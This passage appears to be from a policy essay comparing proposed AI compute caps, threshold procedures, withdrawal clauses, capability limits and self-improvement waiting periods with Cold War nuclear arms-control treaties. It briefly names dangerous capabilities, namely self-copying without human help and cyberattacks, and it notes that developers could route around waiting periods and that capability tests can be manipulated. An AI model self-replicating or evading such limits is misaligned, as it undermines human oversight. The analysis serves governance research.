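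The loose ceiling may not have caused this long delay. The failure of Carter's proposal in 1977 suggests that deep cuts were not possible then, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan disrupted the talks. Some of the work on SALT was also useful for START I, which still counted launchers and kept much of the definition of a heavy missile and the rule against interfering with the other side's satellites. START I limited the Soviet Union to 154 heavy missiles, half of the 308 that SALT II had allowed.

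But the two governments needed much less of a base than Kissinger suggested. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the figures of 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads at Reykjavik in October 1986, five months after Reagan had given up the SALT limits. The INF Treaty is an even clearer counterexample, because the two countries went straight from no limit on intermediate-range missiles to zero, six years after talks began. Gorbachev's willingness to make large cuts explains both treaties better than an earlier ceiling does.

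The INF case does support another of Kissinger's claims, that Moscow would accept lower numbers only if it faced a large American program. The United States had begun deploying its own intermediate-range missiles in Europe in 1983. But that is an argument for bargaining from strength, which doesn't require a loose ceiling.

Delaying reductions would be far more harmful for AI. The Vladivostok accord allowed the two countries to wait about six years, until 1980–81, before starting talks on reductions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, half the rate of the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues. Even at the slower rate, a fixed compute cap would permit 729 times (3⁶) as much effective compute after six years. If negotiators started with a loose cap on AI, they would need to write the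 reductions into the first agreement.

### Who could change an AI threshold

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to the numbers and an executive council decides on them by consensus. The technical body is led by a director-general with a four-year term, and the council at first consists only of the United States and China. If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general can change a training threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

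This is much faster than revising a SALT limit was. But either country can still block any permanent change, which leaves the old number in place. That default would hold forces steady under a launcher limit, but a compute cap would need frequent cuts. To keep effective compute constant at the threefold rate, the council would have to lower the cap by almost 9 percent every month, and a country that benefited from the looser limit could veto each cut.

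An automatic step-down, like the stages in START I, would make reductions the default. The cap could fall threefold a year unless both countries agreed to stop it. But starting from the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations, it would drop below 10²² in a little over four years. Under the draft, anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval, and 16 H100s can complete a run of about that size in a week. If restrictions on research had meanwhile slowed the improvement in algorithms, this schedule would ban many harmless models.

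The draft also has a rule that makes its cap a poor target. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A country therefore has no right to train up to the maximum, whereas the United States had a right to 2,400 launchers. An official calling for a national program to use the full allowance would first have to explain why the rival's inspectors would approve it. However, the veto could also let one country obstruct the other's harmless research, which may make the arrangement hard to accept.

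### How countries could leave

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest conditions for ending it, such as a research field with a record of solving AI safety problems over several years. Finke examined major weapons and environmental treaties and found none with such conditions. The treaties mostly set a duration and a procedure for withdrawal.

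Finke proposes a shorter agreement built around that gap. It would end after five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties rejected the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives them time to learn, but favors whoever wants the agreement to end, because the parties must agree to extend it. Finke also points out that developers who expected the limit to disappear could spend the last years preparing for larger runs.

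Under this plan, a country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. START I required six months' notice and New START required three. Finke chose four months because the fastest recent frontier data center took that long to build. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit, a member could withdraw and be free to respond by the time the outsider had finished building its data center.

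That reasoning protects the country that wants to leave. The remaining members would probably want longer notice, because a departing member might already have the chips and could finish a large training run within days of the notice period ending. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

### Limits on what a model can do

A limit on capability would directly restrict what an AI system can do, which is what matters. Developers could not get around it by using computing operations more efficiently, so negotiators would not have to keep lowering it. Finke gives examples of what an agreement might prohibit, such as systems that can copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level.

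Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits of this kind but chose compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A compute cap can stop a training run before it starts, while a capability test finds a dangerous model only after it exists, and the test can also be inaccurate or easy to manipulate. Finke notes that no existing definition of capability levels would hold up against developers trying to get around it.

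Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related approach in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before using it. He thinks auditors lack a mature science of risk and that commercial pressure would lead them to approve dangerous models. Stopping only when a model is judged dangerous may also be too late, since someone could steal the model or the methods behind it. And a company has less reason to run a test if a bad result can halt its work. These objections are persuasive for an agreement between rival governments, each of which would also suspect the other's auditors. Capability tests can still be one useful source of information for deciding where to set a simpler limit.

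### Waiting periods

The newest alternative limits time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

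Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). Critics want a much larger slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

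Two analyses estimate how much delay these waits would cause. One is Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other is *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, by Gould and Bostock (2026). The table also includes Dean and Larsen's estimate for their limit on shares of computing power:

| Measure | Source | Milestone | Estimated delay |
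|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
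| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Dean and Larsen | rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | about a year |

The waits have limited effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The similar results don't independently confirm each other, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Dean and Larsen published their estimate with the same group. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades to its own researchers.

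In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge that a cap on research computing is about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more lasting effects. They also consider a freeze that would permanently bar companies from using models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Westover would accept a six-month wait as a stopgap.

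A waiting period has a clear advantage over a fixed compute cap because a 60-day wait holds back a larger improvement when progress speeds up. It also creates no maximum that a government could ask its legislature for money to reach. But the number could still lead companies to test less. A company that would have tested a new model for 90 days might stop after 60 because the law now treats 60 as enough.

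Rival countries would find such a rule hard to enforce on each other. Satellites can detect a large data center but not which model the researchers inside are using. Amodei's outline is for American law, under which regulators could place evaluators inside companies. A waiting period agreed between the United States and China would need inspectors with similar access, or chips that could report what they were running.
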